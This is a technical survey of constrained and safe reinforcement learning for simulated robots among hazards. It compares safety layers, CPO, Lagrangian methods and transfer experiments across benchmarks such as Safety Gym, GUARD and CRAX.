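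SB-TRPO is the best example of the expected pattern. Each update aims for at least 75% of the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. With this setting unchanged, Car completed 99% of Circle episodes without a violation but only 66% of Goal episodes. Car also earned a reasonable return in Circle, so it wasn't safe there just because it was inactive.

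CPO's low cost in Circle means much less because, with a limit of 0, any measured cost can send CPO into its recovery step, which ignores reward. In the recorded videos, its car moved back and forth near the centre of the circle and rarely got near a wall. In Goal, it avoided the area with the hazards and targets.

Wagner and colleagues suggest why a cost limit of zero is harder to meet among hazards. They estimate that learning to make progress requires a cost of around 17 in the hardest navigation tasks but well below 1 in Circle. In Circle, a robot can tighten its loop to stay inside the walls and still earn reward, but in Goal it has to travel through the clutter to reach targets.

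### Results from other code and another suite

*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) reports that PCPO and IPO, a method with a logarithmic penalty, earned good returns in Goal and Button but found no policy that met the limit of 25. Both implementations came from OmniSafe, a different library. In Ji and colleagues' results, PCPO met the same limit with four of the five robots in Goal and missed it with four of the five in Circle. So the evidence that PCPO is unsafe among hazards depends on the implementation, at least in Goal.

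The paper's own algorithm, IP3O, shows how easily the effects of tuning can be confused with those of geometry. Let *z* be the predicted cost minus the limit. Above the limit, the penalty is *z*. Below it, the penalty is $\alpha(e^{z/\alpha} - 1)$, which is negative and so rewards the agent for staying further below the limit. The slope, $e^{z/\alpha}$, measures the strength of that incentive. Half a unit below the limit, the slope is 0.61 with α = 1 but only 0.007 with α = 0.1.

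Hazra and colleagues used α = 0.1 for Goal and Button, and α = 1 for their boundary and obstacle tasks in Bullet-Safety-Gym. They acknowledge that the lower value led to frequent violations. IP3O's results at a boundary in one suite and among hazards in the other therefore differ in suite and incentive setting as well as in the shape of the safe set.

*CRAX* keeps the limit at 25, uses ten seeds, and trains every agent for 500 million steps. It reports the share of its eight tasks in which each algorithm was safe.

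| Algorithm | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| PPO with PID Lagrangian | 100% | 50% | 88% |
| FOCOPS | 75% | 88% | 88% |
| P3O | 62% | 75% | 75% |
| CRPO | 75% | 62% | 38% |
| Cost subtracted from reward | 88% | 38% | 25% |

The last row shows results for an ordinary fixed penalty, not a constrained method. It was safe as often as PPO-Lagrangian at level 1, but in only two of the eight tasks at level 3. PPO-Lagrangian stayed safe at the higher levels but did not earn high rewards. A fixed penalty that happens to suit an easy task can therefore look as good there as a method that adapts its penalty.

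These percentages cover running and reaching tasks as well as navigation, so they measure the effect of general difficulty rather than of hazards. Rankings by reward can also change with a setting unrelated to safety. In Point Push, three algorithms earned rewards between 25 and 34 when the PPO setting that limits how far a policy can change in one update was 0.3. Lowering it to 0.1 raised their rewards to about 81, ahead of FOCOPS.

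### What this says about convexity

The comparison gives good reason to doubt that wall results predict hazard results. An algorithm that keeps its cost within the limit in Circle may well exceed it in Goal, and one that exceeds the limit in Circle may stay within it in Goal. The comparison doesn't support the claim that convex safe sets are easier to learn, because the direction of the overall difference depends on the cost limit and the two convex tasks, Circle and Velocity, gave opposite results. It doesn't refute the claim either, because the reward, layouts and sensors change along with the shape of the safe set.

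A test of convexity would keep Circle's reward, robot and walls and add an obstacle on the path that safe agents follow. The Circle task in *CRAX* is the closest to such a test because its higher levels place cylinders inside the boundary. Those levels also shrink the boundary, so an agent may do worse because it has less room, not because of the cylinders. Running the level 1 arena once with the cylinders added and once with only the smaller boundary would separate the two effects.

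## What happened when action-correction methods met obstacles

The Circle and Goal results come from algorithms that work with a cost budget. Action-correction methods are meant to be stricter, stopping each unsafe action before the agent carries it out. Several groups have retrained the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues, or a method derived from it, in environments with obstacles. It again prevented every violation in one of them, where the agents could measure every distance exactly. In most of the others it removed only part of the cost, and with a four-legged robot it made the cost several times higher.

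### Three agents that must not collide

The successful case is the multi-agent version by Sheebaelhamd and colleagues. Three agents move in a plane towards separate targets, and each is an obstacle to the other two. The safe set is therefore non-convex. For example, two agents that swap places along a straight line are safe at the start and end but collide halfway.

In normal runs, the agents had no collisions during training or testing, over ten seeds of 8,000 episodes each. Much of the original method stayed the same. The safety signals were distances, each predicted by a network with ten hidden neurons that was trained on random actions. The agents set their accelerations, so they had inertia, like the ships in the Spaceship tasks. The main change was that a solver for the whole quadratic program replaced the one-constraint formula.

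This test is easier than a room full of hazards in one respect. The layer corrects all three agents together, so when two get too close it can steer both away, whereas near a fixed hazard it can only steer the agent.

The lack of collisions also depended on undisturbed conditions. When random disturbances pushed the agents around, trained agents with the ordinary layer had 45% as many collisions as agents without one. After unsafe starts, they had 10% as many. Adding slack variables, which loosen the limits in exchange for a penalty, reduced these figures to about 3% and 4%, respectively.

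Programs also become infeasible when the obstacles stand still. In the experiments of *PoSafeNet* (January 2026), which used three circular obstacles, quadratic programs without slack often became infeasible. The quadrotor layer of Cesareo and colleagues (2026) solves for several active constraints at once, which removes one source of error, but the program's prediction can still be wrong and the motors can still be too weak.

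### A linear and a nonlinear layer in Safety Gym

*Safe Online Exploration with Nonlinear Constraints* (Quint, Howell and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the straight-line prediction is the weak point. The experiments used Safety Gym's Point robot in levels 1 and 2 of Goal and in level 1 of Button, where some of the hazards move. Unlike the original layer, neither of the two versions compared had any training before reinforcement learning began.

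Safety Gym supplies a cost of 0 or 1 instead of a distance that the linear model could update, so Quint and colleagues made the model predict the cost itself. If they put nothing in place of the missing distance, the prediction is just $g(s)^{\top}a$, which is always zero for standing still.

Suppose the robot is deep inside a hazard, where the next step has a cost of 1 whatever the robot does, and the policy usually drives forward at 0.8. The best fit is *g* = 1.25, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. With a limit of 0.5, the layer then cuts the forward action to 0.4, which slows the robot down when it should be leaving the hazard.

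The nonlinear layer uses a neural network that predicts cost from the state and action together. Dalal and colleagues had tried a similar network and found the search for a safe action slow and unreliable. Quint and colleagues use a different search that relies on their network being piecewise linear. Each neuron is either on or off, and once the on-off pattern is fixed, the predicted cost is linear in the action.

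1. The policy supplies a bell-shaped distribution over actions.
2. The algorithm takes the neurons one by one. Each splits the remaining actions into an "on" part and an "off" part.
3. For each part, it computes bounds on the predicted cost. If even the lower bound exceeds the limit, it discards that part.
4. It chooses between the remaining parts at random, in proportion to how likely the policy was to pick an action from each.
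5. When a part is entirely safe, it draws an action from there. If it reaches a last part that is only partly safe, it cuts away the unsafe portion first.

The number of parts can double with every neuron, so twenty neurons can produce about a million. The algorithm usually needs far fewer, and the experiments limited the search to 200 milliseconds per action. When time ran out, the robot carried out the least dangerous action found by then.

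This procedure also changes the action probabilities used by the learning algorithm, PPO. Very unlikely actions can make PPO's updates unstable. The original layer can cause this problem because it replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, which the policy may have had almost no chance of choosing. Removing the unsafe part of the distribution lets PPO use the correct probability for the action chosen from those that remain.

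The nonlinear model was only slightly more accurate than the linear one. On data from an unsafe policy for Point, it recognised 75.9% of unsafe cases and 79.2% of safe cases, compared with 73.7% and 74.5% for the linear model. The gains were similar for the car and a little larger for the four-legged Doggo. Neither model is accurate enough to prevent most violations without interfering often. If 5% of steps are unsafe, about five in six of the nonlinear model's warnings and about seven in eight of the linear model's are false alarms.

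The effect on training was much larger. With the linear layer, the policy tended to become over-cautious partway through, sometimes so much that the robot could do nothing useful. Its cost rate was well below plain PPO's, but Quint and colleagues suspect this was because the robot was inactive. With the nonlinear layer, returns in Goal 1 and Button 1 were close to plain PPO's, and the cost rate fell by about 10% or more. In Goal 2, the nonlinear agent also began to collapse but recovered and finished with a much higher return than the linear one.

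The nonlinear layer avoided the collapse but reduced violations by only about 10%. A better signal may not be enough either, since Basler's pre-trained linear layer measured distances and still prevented hardly any violations in Goal 1.

### How the Unrolling Safety Layer works

Both of those layers look one step ahead. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Unrolling Safety Layer (USL), which looks further ahead and also trains the policy to propose safer actions before any correction.

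It starts with a learned estimate of long-term cost,

$$Q_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k c_{t+k} \ \Big|\ s_t = s,\ a_t = a\Big],$$

which is the discounted cost the agent should expect if it takes action *a* now and follows its policy afterwards. The requirement is $Q_c(s,a) \le \delta$ in every state, with δ = 0.1 in all the experiments.

The estimate $Q_c$ replaces the one-step prediction and addresses three of the assumptions that fail among hazards. An agent heading for a hazard too fast to stop already has a high $Q_c$, so the correction can begin while there is still room. The estimate also rises before contact, so it gives warning even though the cost itself is only 0 or 1. And because $Q_c$ adds up cost from every hazard, there is only one constraint, rather than several that could be active at once.

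The threshold is looser than it looks. With a discount factor of 0.99, it rules out an unsafe step that is certain to happen within the next 229 steps, but it allows a 10% chance of an unsafe step right now if nothing else goes wrong later.

Next comes the training of the policy. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-Q(s,\pi(s)) + \kappa \max\big(0,\ Q_c(s,\pi(s)) - \delta\big)\big],$$

where *Q* is the usual estimate of long-term reward and κ is a fixed penalty weight, set to 5. If κ is at least as large as the biggest multiplier that the constraint needs in any state, this has the same solution as the constrained problem. Nobody knows that multiplier in advance, so Zhang and colleagues choose a large κ and let the final correction deal with what is left over.

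A layer that only shortens dangerous actions leaves an agent stuck in front of a disc. A policy trained with a penalty for proposing dangerous actions can learn to propose a way around the disc, because the penalty gives it direct feedback on which proposals are dangerous.

Finally, the layer corrects the proposed action by small gradient steps:

$$a^{k+1} = a^k - \frac{\eta}{Z_k}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial a^k}\big[Q_c(s,a^k) - \delta\big]^+ .$$

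The superscript + replaces negative values with zero, so the steps stop as soon as the estimate is within the threshold. $Z_k$ is the largest component of the gradient, so the most sensitive part of the action moves by exactly η = 0.05 each step. The layer takes at most 20 steps, enough to bring an action from 1 to 0.

Suppose the policy proposes (0.8, 0.1), forwards and slightly to the left, with $Q_c$ = 0.16 and a gradient of (0.4, −0.2). The first correction step changes the action to (0.75, 0.125) and lowers the estimate by 0.025. If the gradient stays the same, after three steps the estimate is 0.085 and the action is (0.65, 0.175), so the agent moves more slowly and turns a little further left.

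Using gradient steps instead of the closed formula removes the assumption that cost is linear in the action, because the layer recomputes the gradient after each step. Gradient steps also always return an action, even when none is safe, but that action isn't guaranteed to be good. The steps can end in a local minimum, and if a hazard is directly ahead, so that left and right are equally dangerous, the gradient has no sideways component and the layer only brakes.

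### Three tasks with obstacles and three without

Zhang and colleagues compared USL with four other constrained methods on six tasks, with five seeds each. All of them learned from a binary cost. The table shows the percentage of unsafe steps after training. TD3, a refinement of DDPG, has no constraint. Recovery RL switches to a separate recovery policy whenever the estimated risk is too high.

| Task | What is unsafe | TD3 | Safety layer | Recovery RL | Lagrangian | USL |
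|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeedLimit | a four-legged robot running too fast | 95.3 | 12.7 | 15.1 | 27.2 | 0.6 |
| Stabilization | a pole on a cart turning too fast | 12.9 | 7.0 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.0 |
| PathTracking | a quadrotor leaving a rectangle | 48.4 | 18.8 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| Safety Gym | Point entering hazards | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| PandaPush | a robot arm hitting a cube | 12.6 | 6.3 | 0.7 | 6.3 | 0.2 |
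| SafeDriving | a car hitting others or leaving the road | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The safety layer removed between 46% and 87% of the unconstrained cost in the first three tasks, which have no obstacles, and between 4% and 50% in the last three. The layer also did badly without obstacles, so the difference may not be due to them. PathTracking has the same kind of constraint as the 2018 tasks, a convex region surrounded by walls, and the quadrotor still spent almost a fifth of its time outside that region.

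Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for the layer's poor results: errors in the linear approximation, and a correction that looks only one step ahead. The quadrotor illustrates the second particularly well. In the planar model that Yuan and colleagues provide in safe-control-gym, the sideways position *x* and the tilt θ obey

$$\ddot{x} = \frac{\sin\theta\,(T_1 + T_2)}{m}, \qquad \ddot{\theta} = \frac{(T_2 - T_1)\,\ell}{I},$$

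where $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the thrusts on the two sides, *m* is the mass, *I* the moment of inertia and ℓ the distance from the centre at which the thrusts act. When the quadrotor is level, sin θ is zero, so neither thrust produces any sideways acceleration. The quadrotor has to tilt first and only then begins to brake.

In a one-step model of a quadrotor, the distance to a side wall hardly depends on the action, even if that distance is measured exactly. The quadrotor can respond to a height limit at once, because total thrust acts directly on height. A one-step layer may therefore work for the floor of an empty room but not for its side walls.

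Delay is a weaker explanation for the cart with a pole, because a force on the cart changes the pole's rotation immediately. The safety layer still removed less than half of the violations, and the binary cost is a more likely cause. Zhang and colleagues used a binary cost because designing a smoother signal for each task takes specialist knowledge, but the safety layer was built to use one.

USL did much better, although it had more difficulty with the hazards in Safety Gym than with any other task. Its agent still made 15 unsafe steps in every 1,000, and its return was 6.4, compared with 13.7 for TD3. That is 47% of TD3's return at 28% of its cost. The Lagrangian method kept 90% of the return at 46% of the cost, which many users would prefer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that USL reaches almost zero cost with competitive returns across the tasks, but the Safety Gym result is a clear exception.

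After training in Safety Gym, the agent with the original safety layer had nearly the same return and cost as TD3. During training, 5.8% of its steps were unsafe, compared with 12.8% for TD3. The safety layer would therefore look useful in an average over training but not in a test of the finished policy.

Zhang and colleagues tested USL with each of its two parts removed in turn. In SpeedLimit, correction alone left 38.9% of steps unsafe, penalty training alone left 5.1%, and the two together left 0.6%, so training the policy contributed more than correcting its actions. In PathTracking, either part alone brought the figure below 1%, though correction alone lowered the return from about 242 to 212. The size of the improvement in PathTracking is uncertain because the paper reports an unconstrained rate of 24% in this experiment and 48% in the main comparison. Neither task has obstacles, so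 the experiment doesn't show which part matters more among hazards.

USL took 2.5 milliseconds per action, which is five times as long as TD3 but still manageable. It usually met the constraint within five of its 20 correction steps.

### The same hazards with nine robots

In *GUARD*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested both layers on many more robots. They built every algorithm on TRPO, set the target cost to zero and used two seeds. Agents with a layer spent the first third of the run training without a constraint, and the data from that phase trained the safety model. The table gives return, then cost per episode, for the Goal task with eight fixed hazards.

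| Robot | TRPO, unconstrained | Safety layer | USL | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 26.2 / 7.5 | 19.1 / 3.5 | 24.7 / 7.0 | 25.5 / 2.5 |
| Swimmer | 31.5 / 11.4 | 9.2 / 4.4 | 30.3 / 10.2 | 19.6 / 4.3 |
| Drone | 19.6 / 1.7 | 11.0 / 0.2 | 17.4 / 1.1 | 17.5 / 1.0 |
| Arm with 3 joints | 19.9 / 23.9 | 4.2 / 0.5 | 15.7 / 8.7 | 6.1 / 2.1 |
| Arm with 6 joints | 4.4 / 15.0 | 2.1 / 14.2 | 2.6 / 9.4 | 1.2 / 6.9 |
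| Hopper, one leg | 32.8 / 7.3 | 26.1 / 8.9 | 32.6 / 8.2 | 24.2 / 6.4 |
| Walker, two legs | 56.7 / 9.8 | 40.0 / 12.7 | 57.1 / 9.9 | 33.8 / 3.4 |
| Humanoid, two legs | 11.7 / 8.2 | 9.2 / 10.1 | 10.9 / 9.3 | 6.1 / 7.7 |
| Ant, four legs | 59.4 / 8.0 | 24.1 / 46.0 | 59.2 / 9.2 | 35.0 / 2.8 |

The safety layer lowered cost for all five robots without legs and raised it for all four with legs. For the drone and the three-joint arm, its cost was the lowest of any algorithm compared. For Ant, cost was nearly six times as high as without the layer.

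Two seeds are very few, but the pattern also appeared in a second environment. Against eight "ghosts", hazards that move towards the robot, the layer lowered cost for the same five robots and raised it for the same four. The split was less clear in the other tasks. In Defense, where the robot has to keep moving targets out of a protected area, the layer lowered cost for every robot, including Ant.

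Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure with Ant to its strongly nonlinear dynamics, which a linear model can't represent. A torque at one knee may push the body forwards or backwards depending on which feet are on the ground. The layer may also stop Ant from walking properly while it is inside a hazard, which is an area robots can walk through, so that cost builds up at every step. Ant's return fell by more than half, which would fit that explanation, but the paper doesn't test it.

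The safety layer lowered the return with all nine robots. With it, the three-joint arm had a very low cost but earned only 21% of the unconstrained return. For Point, TRPO-Lagrangian had both a higher return and a lower cost than the safety layer. *GUARD* first says the two layers reduce cost more than CPO and the Lagrangian methods, but later ranks them last for safety. The Goal results with fixed hazards support the later statement, except for the drone and the three-joint arm.

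The two layers also ranked in opposite order in the two papers. With the Point robot among hazards, Zhang and colleagues found that the original layer removed 4% of the cost and USL removed 72%. In *GUARD*, the original layer removed 53% and USL removed 6%.

One likely reason is that *GUARD* describes USL only as a gradient correction and doesn't mention the penalty in the policy's training. If the code also omits the penalty, the benchmark tested only the gradient correction, which contributed less than the penalty in SpeedLimit. The papers also differ in learning algorithm, cost threshold and warm-up, any of which could matter. A poor score for "USL" in *GUARD* is therefore weak evidence against the method Zhang and colleagues proposed.

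### Geometry, dynamics or the learned signal

None of these experiments changed only the shape of the safe set, but comparing them narrows down the causes.

| Test of the original layer or its linear model | Safe set | What the agent controls | Safety signal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues | non-convex | acceleration | exact distances | no collisions in normal runs |
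| Goal 1, Basler | non-convex | turning and driving | distance to the nearest obstacle | about as many violations as without the layer |
| Goal and Button, Quint and colleagues | non-convex | turning and driving | 0 or 1 | fewer violations, largely through inactivity |
| PathTracking, Zhang and colleagues | convex | a quadrotor's thrust | 0 or 1 | 18.8% of steps unsafe |
| Goal with the drone, *GUARD* | non-convex | thrust | learned cost | 88% less cost |
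| Goal with Ant, *GUARD* | non-convex | eight joint torques | learned cost | nearly six times the cost |

The layer succeeded in a non-convex safe set and failed in a convex one, so obstacles in the interior don't always defeat it, and it can fail without them. They may still make failure more likely. The stalls in front of a disc result from the geometry, but a violation count would not include them.

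The evidence on dynamics is stronger. *GUARD* changed the robot but kept the task and the number of hazards the same, and the layer went from helpful to harmful. With Ant, the learned prediction fails because the robot's motion is hard to capture with a linear model, so the effects of dynamics and signal can't be fully separated there.

The binary cost probably caused some of the trouble in Quint's and Zhang's experiments. Basler found that supplying a distance doesn't fix the problem, at least for a robot that has to turn before it can steer and that senses its surroundings with lidar.

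Later studies most often reproduced the 2018 finding that a small linear model can prevent violations when the action affects a measured distance quickly and predictably. There were again no violations with the three agents or in Basler's cart task, which has no obstacles. The improvement in reward, which probably came partly from ending each episode at the first violation, was mostly not reproduced. In *GUARD*, where the robot can cross a hazard and continue, every robot earned less reward with the layer.

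Most of these failures do not contradict the claim by Dalal and colleagues, which covered only confined agents with measured distances and enough slack for inertia. Quint's binary costs and *GUARD*'s walking robots fall outside those conditions. PathTracking does confine the agent to a region, but it did not give the layer a distance measurement. The failures are evidence against extending the method to cluttered spaces, which the 2018 paper's remarks about obstacles encourage, but they do not undermine the result in the four rooms.

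## Moving a trained policy from a simple environment to a harder one

The agents with safety layers, like those trained with CPO and Lagrangian methods, trained among the hazards before researchers measured their safety. A policy moved from a simpler environment has not trained among those hazards. It must either work without further training, which researchers call zero-shot transfer, or keep learning where mistakes now matter.

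The most direct test would be to train a policy between walls and then run it among hazards, but the standard suites make this awkward. In Safety-Gymnasium, the Point robot's policy receives 28 numbers in the walled Circle task and 60 in Goal, so a network built for the first can't run in the second. A designer could add hazard lidar to Circle, but it would always read zero because Circle has no hazards. Training changes each weight in the network's first layer in proportion to its input, so the weights on the lidar readings would keep their random starting values. When the robot first met a hazard, those random weights would affect its actions and might turn it towards the hazard as easily as away from it.

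### Two transfer problems

Ray and colleagues pose two problems for future work. The first is how quickly an agent adapts when the safety requirements change but the task stays the same. The second is training an agent on a new task under the same safety requirements, which risks catastrophic forgetting, where the network loses what it learned before, including how to stay safe.

The Safety Gym paper suggests using levels 1 and 2 of each task to study transfer to a harder environment, since the robot and its task stay the same while unsafe objects become denser. Three robots and three tasks give nine pairs of levels, but only some pairs change density alone. In Goal and Push, level 2 also penalises contact with a kind of object that the robot may hit freely at level 1, so an agent may have to unlearn hitting those objects. Both levels of Button penalise contact with hazards, moving objects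 and wrong buttons, and level 2 only adds more hazards and moving objects, so the Button pairs are the best for testing the effect of density.

Ray and colleagues also conjecture that a learned cost function should transfer better than a learned reward function, because a rule such as "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. The rule itself plausibly transfers, but to follow it an agent must predict which actions will break it, and that depends on the robot's speed, brakes and surroundings.

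### From walls in a hallway to poles and people

Knight and Achiam tested the first problem in a long, cluttered hallway. The agent earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost for touching an obstacle. In the low-stakes version, the obstacles are walls across its path, which shift at random each episode so that the agent can't memorise them. The high-stakes versions replace the walls with poles or with simulated people whose movements follow motion-capture recordings.

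The low-stakes hallway already contains obstacles, so an agent that can get through it has learned to steer around things. In the harder environment, the obstacles have different shapes, and some are people, who move.

The robots were Point and the four-legged Doggo. Each had a 50 × 50 pixel depth camera, and a network with memory combined successive images. Training used soft actor-critic with a Lagrangian penalty and a cost limit of 0.01 per step, or 10 in a full episode of 1,000 steps. The baseline was an agent trained from scratch in the high-stakes version. The table gives return, then cost per episode.

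| Robot and obstacles | Trained there from scratch | Moved there without further training |
|---|---|---|
| Point, poles | 1,090 / 0.4 | 756 / 1,000 |
| Point, people | 1,040 / 16 | 935 / 5.5 |
| Doggo, poles | 800 / 1.8 | 877 / 3.1 |
| Doggo, people | 965 / 2.2 | 946 / 3.9 |

Three of the four transferred policies met the cost limit. Knight and Achiam conclude that transferred agents do nearly as well as agents trained from scratch, but Point among poles is a clear exception, with a cost a hundred times the limit. They warn that a transferred agent has never seen round objects and can get stuck between poles. A cost of about one per step would be consistent with an agent that is stuck there for most of the episode. Point is much easier to drive than Doggo, so ease of control did not predict which policy would transfer.

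The costs among people understate how often the robot touches them. Because a simulated person can fall on top of the robot, only the agent's first contact with each person adds to the cost. If each counted contact adds 1, Doggo's cost of 3.9 means it bumped into about four different people per trip. That is within a limit of 10, but most warehouses would find it unacceptable.

Knight and Achiam also let Doggo continue training after the move. It accumulated far less cost in the high-stakes environment than an agent trained there from scratch, and its return was comparable. The comparison excludes the cost of training among walls, which is fair if bumping into a wall does no harm.

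The policy received its latest reward and cost as inputs, and the agent was much less safe in the walled hallway without them. With these inputs, it learned to step back after touching something, while an agent without them could lean on a wall and keep incurring cost. Some of the measured safety therefore came from reacting to contact. A real robot would need a sensor to detect contact, and if the obstacle is a person, the first contact may already injure them.

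Knight and Achiam attribute their result mostly to the similarity between the two environments. They didn't run a version with fixed walls, so the experiment doesn't show how much the random placement helped.

### Carrying over a safety critic

*Learning to be Safe* addresses the second problem. Its method, SQRL, pre-trains a policy and a safety critic where failures are tolerable. The policy is only a starting point for learning the new task, while the critic restrains the agent as it learns. The critic estimates the discounted probability of a future failure:

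$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big],$$

where *I*(*s*) is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, and *s′* and *a′* are the next state and action. The agent then draws only from actions whose estimate is at most a threshold ε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, for example, this rules out any action that is certain to lead to a failure within 21 steps.

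The critic's estimate of an action's danger depends on how the agent behaves afterward. If the training data come from a reckless early policy, even a careful step near an edge looks dangerous, because a fall often followed it. SQRL therefore trains the critic on episodes in which the critic already filters the actions. In tests with 2D navigation, a walking four-legged robot and a five-fingered hand, agents trained with SQRL learned new tasks with substantially fewer falls, drops and other failures than agents trained with standard methods or earlier safe methods.

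The formal problem lets the reward, the dynamics and the starting states change between the two environments, but *I* stays the same. If the state is just the agent's position, adding a hazardous disc to a walled room makes some previously safe positions unsafe, so *I* changes and the old critic rates the disc as open floor. If the state includes distances to nearby objects, the same *I* can cover both rooms. Even then, a critic trained in the empty room has not been trained on states with an object in the middle.

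The published procedure for learning the new task updates the policy and its penalty weight but lists no update for the critic, so the critic's mistakes would persist. If the critic underestimates danger, the agent runs into things. If it rates the danger of every action above ε, the rule leaves the agent no action to choose.

A hand-written measure of danger can have similar problems. In *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021) used a fixed formula based on the distance to an obstacle and how fast that distance changes. With this formula, their algorithm failed to learn a reliably safe policy in the Safety Gym environments with obstacles of size 0.30. When the algorithm adjusted the formula's constants during training, it reached zero violations in every environment. They trained a new policy each time, so this is evidence about reusing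 a safety function, not a policy.

### Hazards near the centre, then near the edges

A new layout can still closely resemble the training layouts. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of goals that appear only on the black squares of a chessboard during training. A goal on a white square is new, but the agent can reach it by interpolating between routes it has learned.

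Obstacles are mostly near the centre of the map in training and near the edges in testing, so that the agent has to extrapolate. A square at distance *d* from the centre receives an obstacle with probability proportional to $e^{-\alpha d}$ in training and $e^{\alpha d}$ in testing. On a 9 × 9 grid with α = 0.5, a square beside the centre is about ten times as likely as a corner to hold an obstacle in training, and about a tenth as likely in testing. Goals follow a similar rule, and the agent starts at the centre, so it usually has further to go in testing.

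The agent adapts in context. Its network weights stay fixed while it reads a growing record of its own past steps, rewards and costs. It plays several episodes in the same layout. It has no lidar and can't see obstacles or goals, so it finds an obstacle only by hitting it.

The paper's method, SCARED, achieved higher returns and lower costs as the record grew, and it stayed within the cost budget in nearly all episodes. The alternatives did worse. A network trained to imitate the learning histories of PPO-Lagrangian agents performed fairly well on the grid, but with simulated Point and Car robots its returns improved without its costs falling. Methods that updated their weights during testing also did not learn to behave safely.

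The falling costs show that the agent can learn and remember where the obstacles are in a new layout, but they don't show that it can avoid an obstacle it has never touched. If the layout changed every episode, as it does in Safety Gym, the record of past collisions would help little. The first episode's cost is therefore the most relevant figure for a robot entering an unfamiliar building.

### One fixed obstacle and a new starting point

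Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026) changed even less in *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*. In their Car tasks, the obstacle stays in place while the start, the goal or both shift by a fixed distance from one task to the next. The agent trains on the first five tasks and is tested on the next 15 without retraining, so the last test is 15 shifts beyond the last training task.

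Each agent's score is the percentage of visited states that break the conditions on a certificate, a learned function of the state and the task. The certificate should be negative in unsafe states. Along a successful path, it should stay at or above zero and fall steadily until the agent reaches the goal.

In obstacle tasks with the car and a robot arm, some runs had violation rates above 90%, and most algorithms solved few unseen tasks. Every step after a collision counts as a violation, so a 90% rate does not mean that an agent spent 90% of its time in collisions. An agent that crashes after three steps of a 30-step episode gets the same rate. A safe agent that wanders away from its goal also collects violations. The number of unseen tasks solved is easier to interpret, and the two measures agreed closely.

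Agents did similarly badly in Car2D, where the state is just two coordinates, so complicated dynamics are unlikely to be the main cause. Without the obstacle, the algorithms designed to generalise had consistently low violation rates. This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of one obstacle on transfer. The experiment tested PPO and several algorithms for generalisation but no constrained ones, so it doesn't show how a Lagrangian method or CPO would have done.

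The paper proves that if a certificate function meets the conditions on a set of demonstrations, those demonstrations are safe and reach their goals. The proof doesn't cover a new agent on a new task, where the certificate network is also extrapolating. The certificate is more useful for finding the step at which an agent's behaviour goes wrong, which a success count can't show.

### A new task or a damaged robot

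Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, tested agents that keep learning through a series of abrupt changes. In one benchmark, a robot arm closes a faucet, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats the sequence. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal, and the cost is the mug's tilt in degrees. The safety rule stays the same when the task changes, as in Ray and colleagues' second problem.

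| Algorithm | Tasks completed | Total cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, unconstrained | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | 85% | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 12% | 55,758 |
| PPO with PID Lagrangian | 1% | 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 25,014 |

Safe EWC, the paper's own method, subtracts cost from the reward and discourages changes to network weights that mattered in earlier tasks. The standard deviations of the costs were about as large as the averages or larger, so small differences in cost mean little. Still, no algorithm was both good at the tasks and careful with the mug.

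CPO's cost jumped when the task changed from the faucet to the button, and again when the button task returned. The mug's position was random in every episode and the agent observed it, so memorised positions can't explain the jumps. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgot the safety constraint when the reward changed. Safe EWC avoided the jumps but, as the table shows, rarely completed a task.

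The other benchmarks keep the task and change the dynamics. A running robot loses its front or back legs and later gets them back, while its speed limit stays the same. When a simulated cheetah returned to a body it had trained with before, CPO lost more of its earlier performance than the PID Lagrangian method did (a normalised loss of 0.59 against 0.24). Staying under the speed limit is weak evidence of safety in this benchmark, because a robot that runs badly rarely exceeds it.

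### Which changes the studies cover

| Study | Layout | Hazard density | Task | Dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Achiam | random throughout, new obstacle shapes | not tested separately | same | same robot, but people move |
| *Learning to be Safe* | unsafe states stay the same | same | can change | can change |
| Moeini and colleagues, obstacle tasks | centre to edges | not tested separately | same, with goals further away | same |
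| Subramanian and colleagues | fixed obstacle, new start or goal | one obstacle or none | same | same |
| Coursey and colleagues, robot arm | mug placed at random throughout | one mug | changes | same arm, different objects |
| Coursey and colleagues, damaged robots | no hazards | no hazards | same | legs removed and restored |

None of these studies moves a policy from an environment with a few hazards to one with many while holding everything else fixed, and none starts with a policy trained only in an empty room. The two levels of Button would be convenient for the first test.

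### Checks before deployment

A tester should first run the policy with learning switched off on three sets of layouts: those from training, new ones from the same generator, and ones from a deliberately different generator, such as one that places hazards at the edges instead of the centre. If cost rises on the second set, the policy has probably memorised layouts. If it rises only on the third, the policy may avoid hazards well only when they are in the kinds of places where they appeared during training.

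A few changes to a single layout can then show whether the policy responds to hazards or to positions:

- Remove a hazard that the agent usually goes round. If it still makes the detour across empty floor, it has learned a route.
- Put a hazard on the agent's usual path. An agent that has learned positions will drive into it.
- Replace the lidar readings with a recording from another episode. If the path hardly changes, the policy is ignoring its sensors.
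- Shift the hazards, the start and the target together by the same distance, leaving plenty of room at the walls. The path should shift with them.

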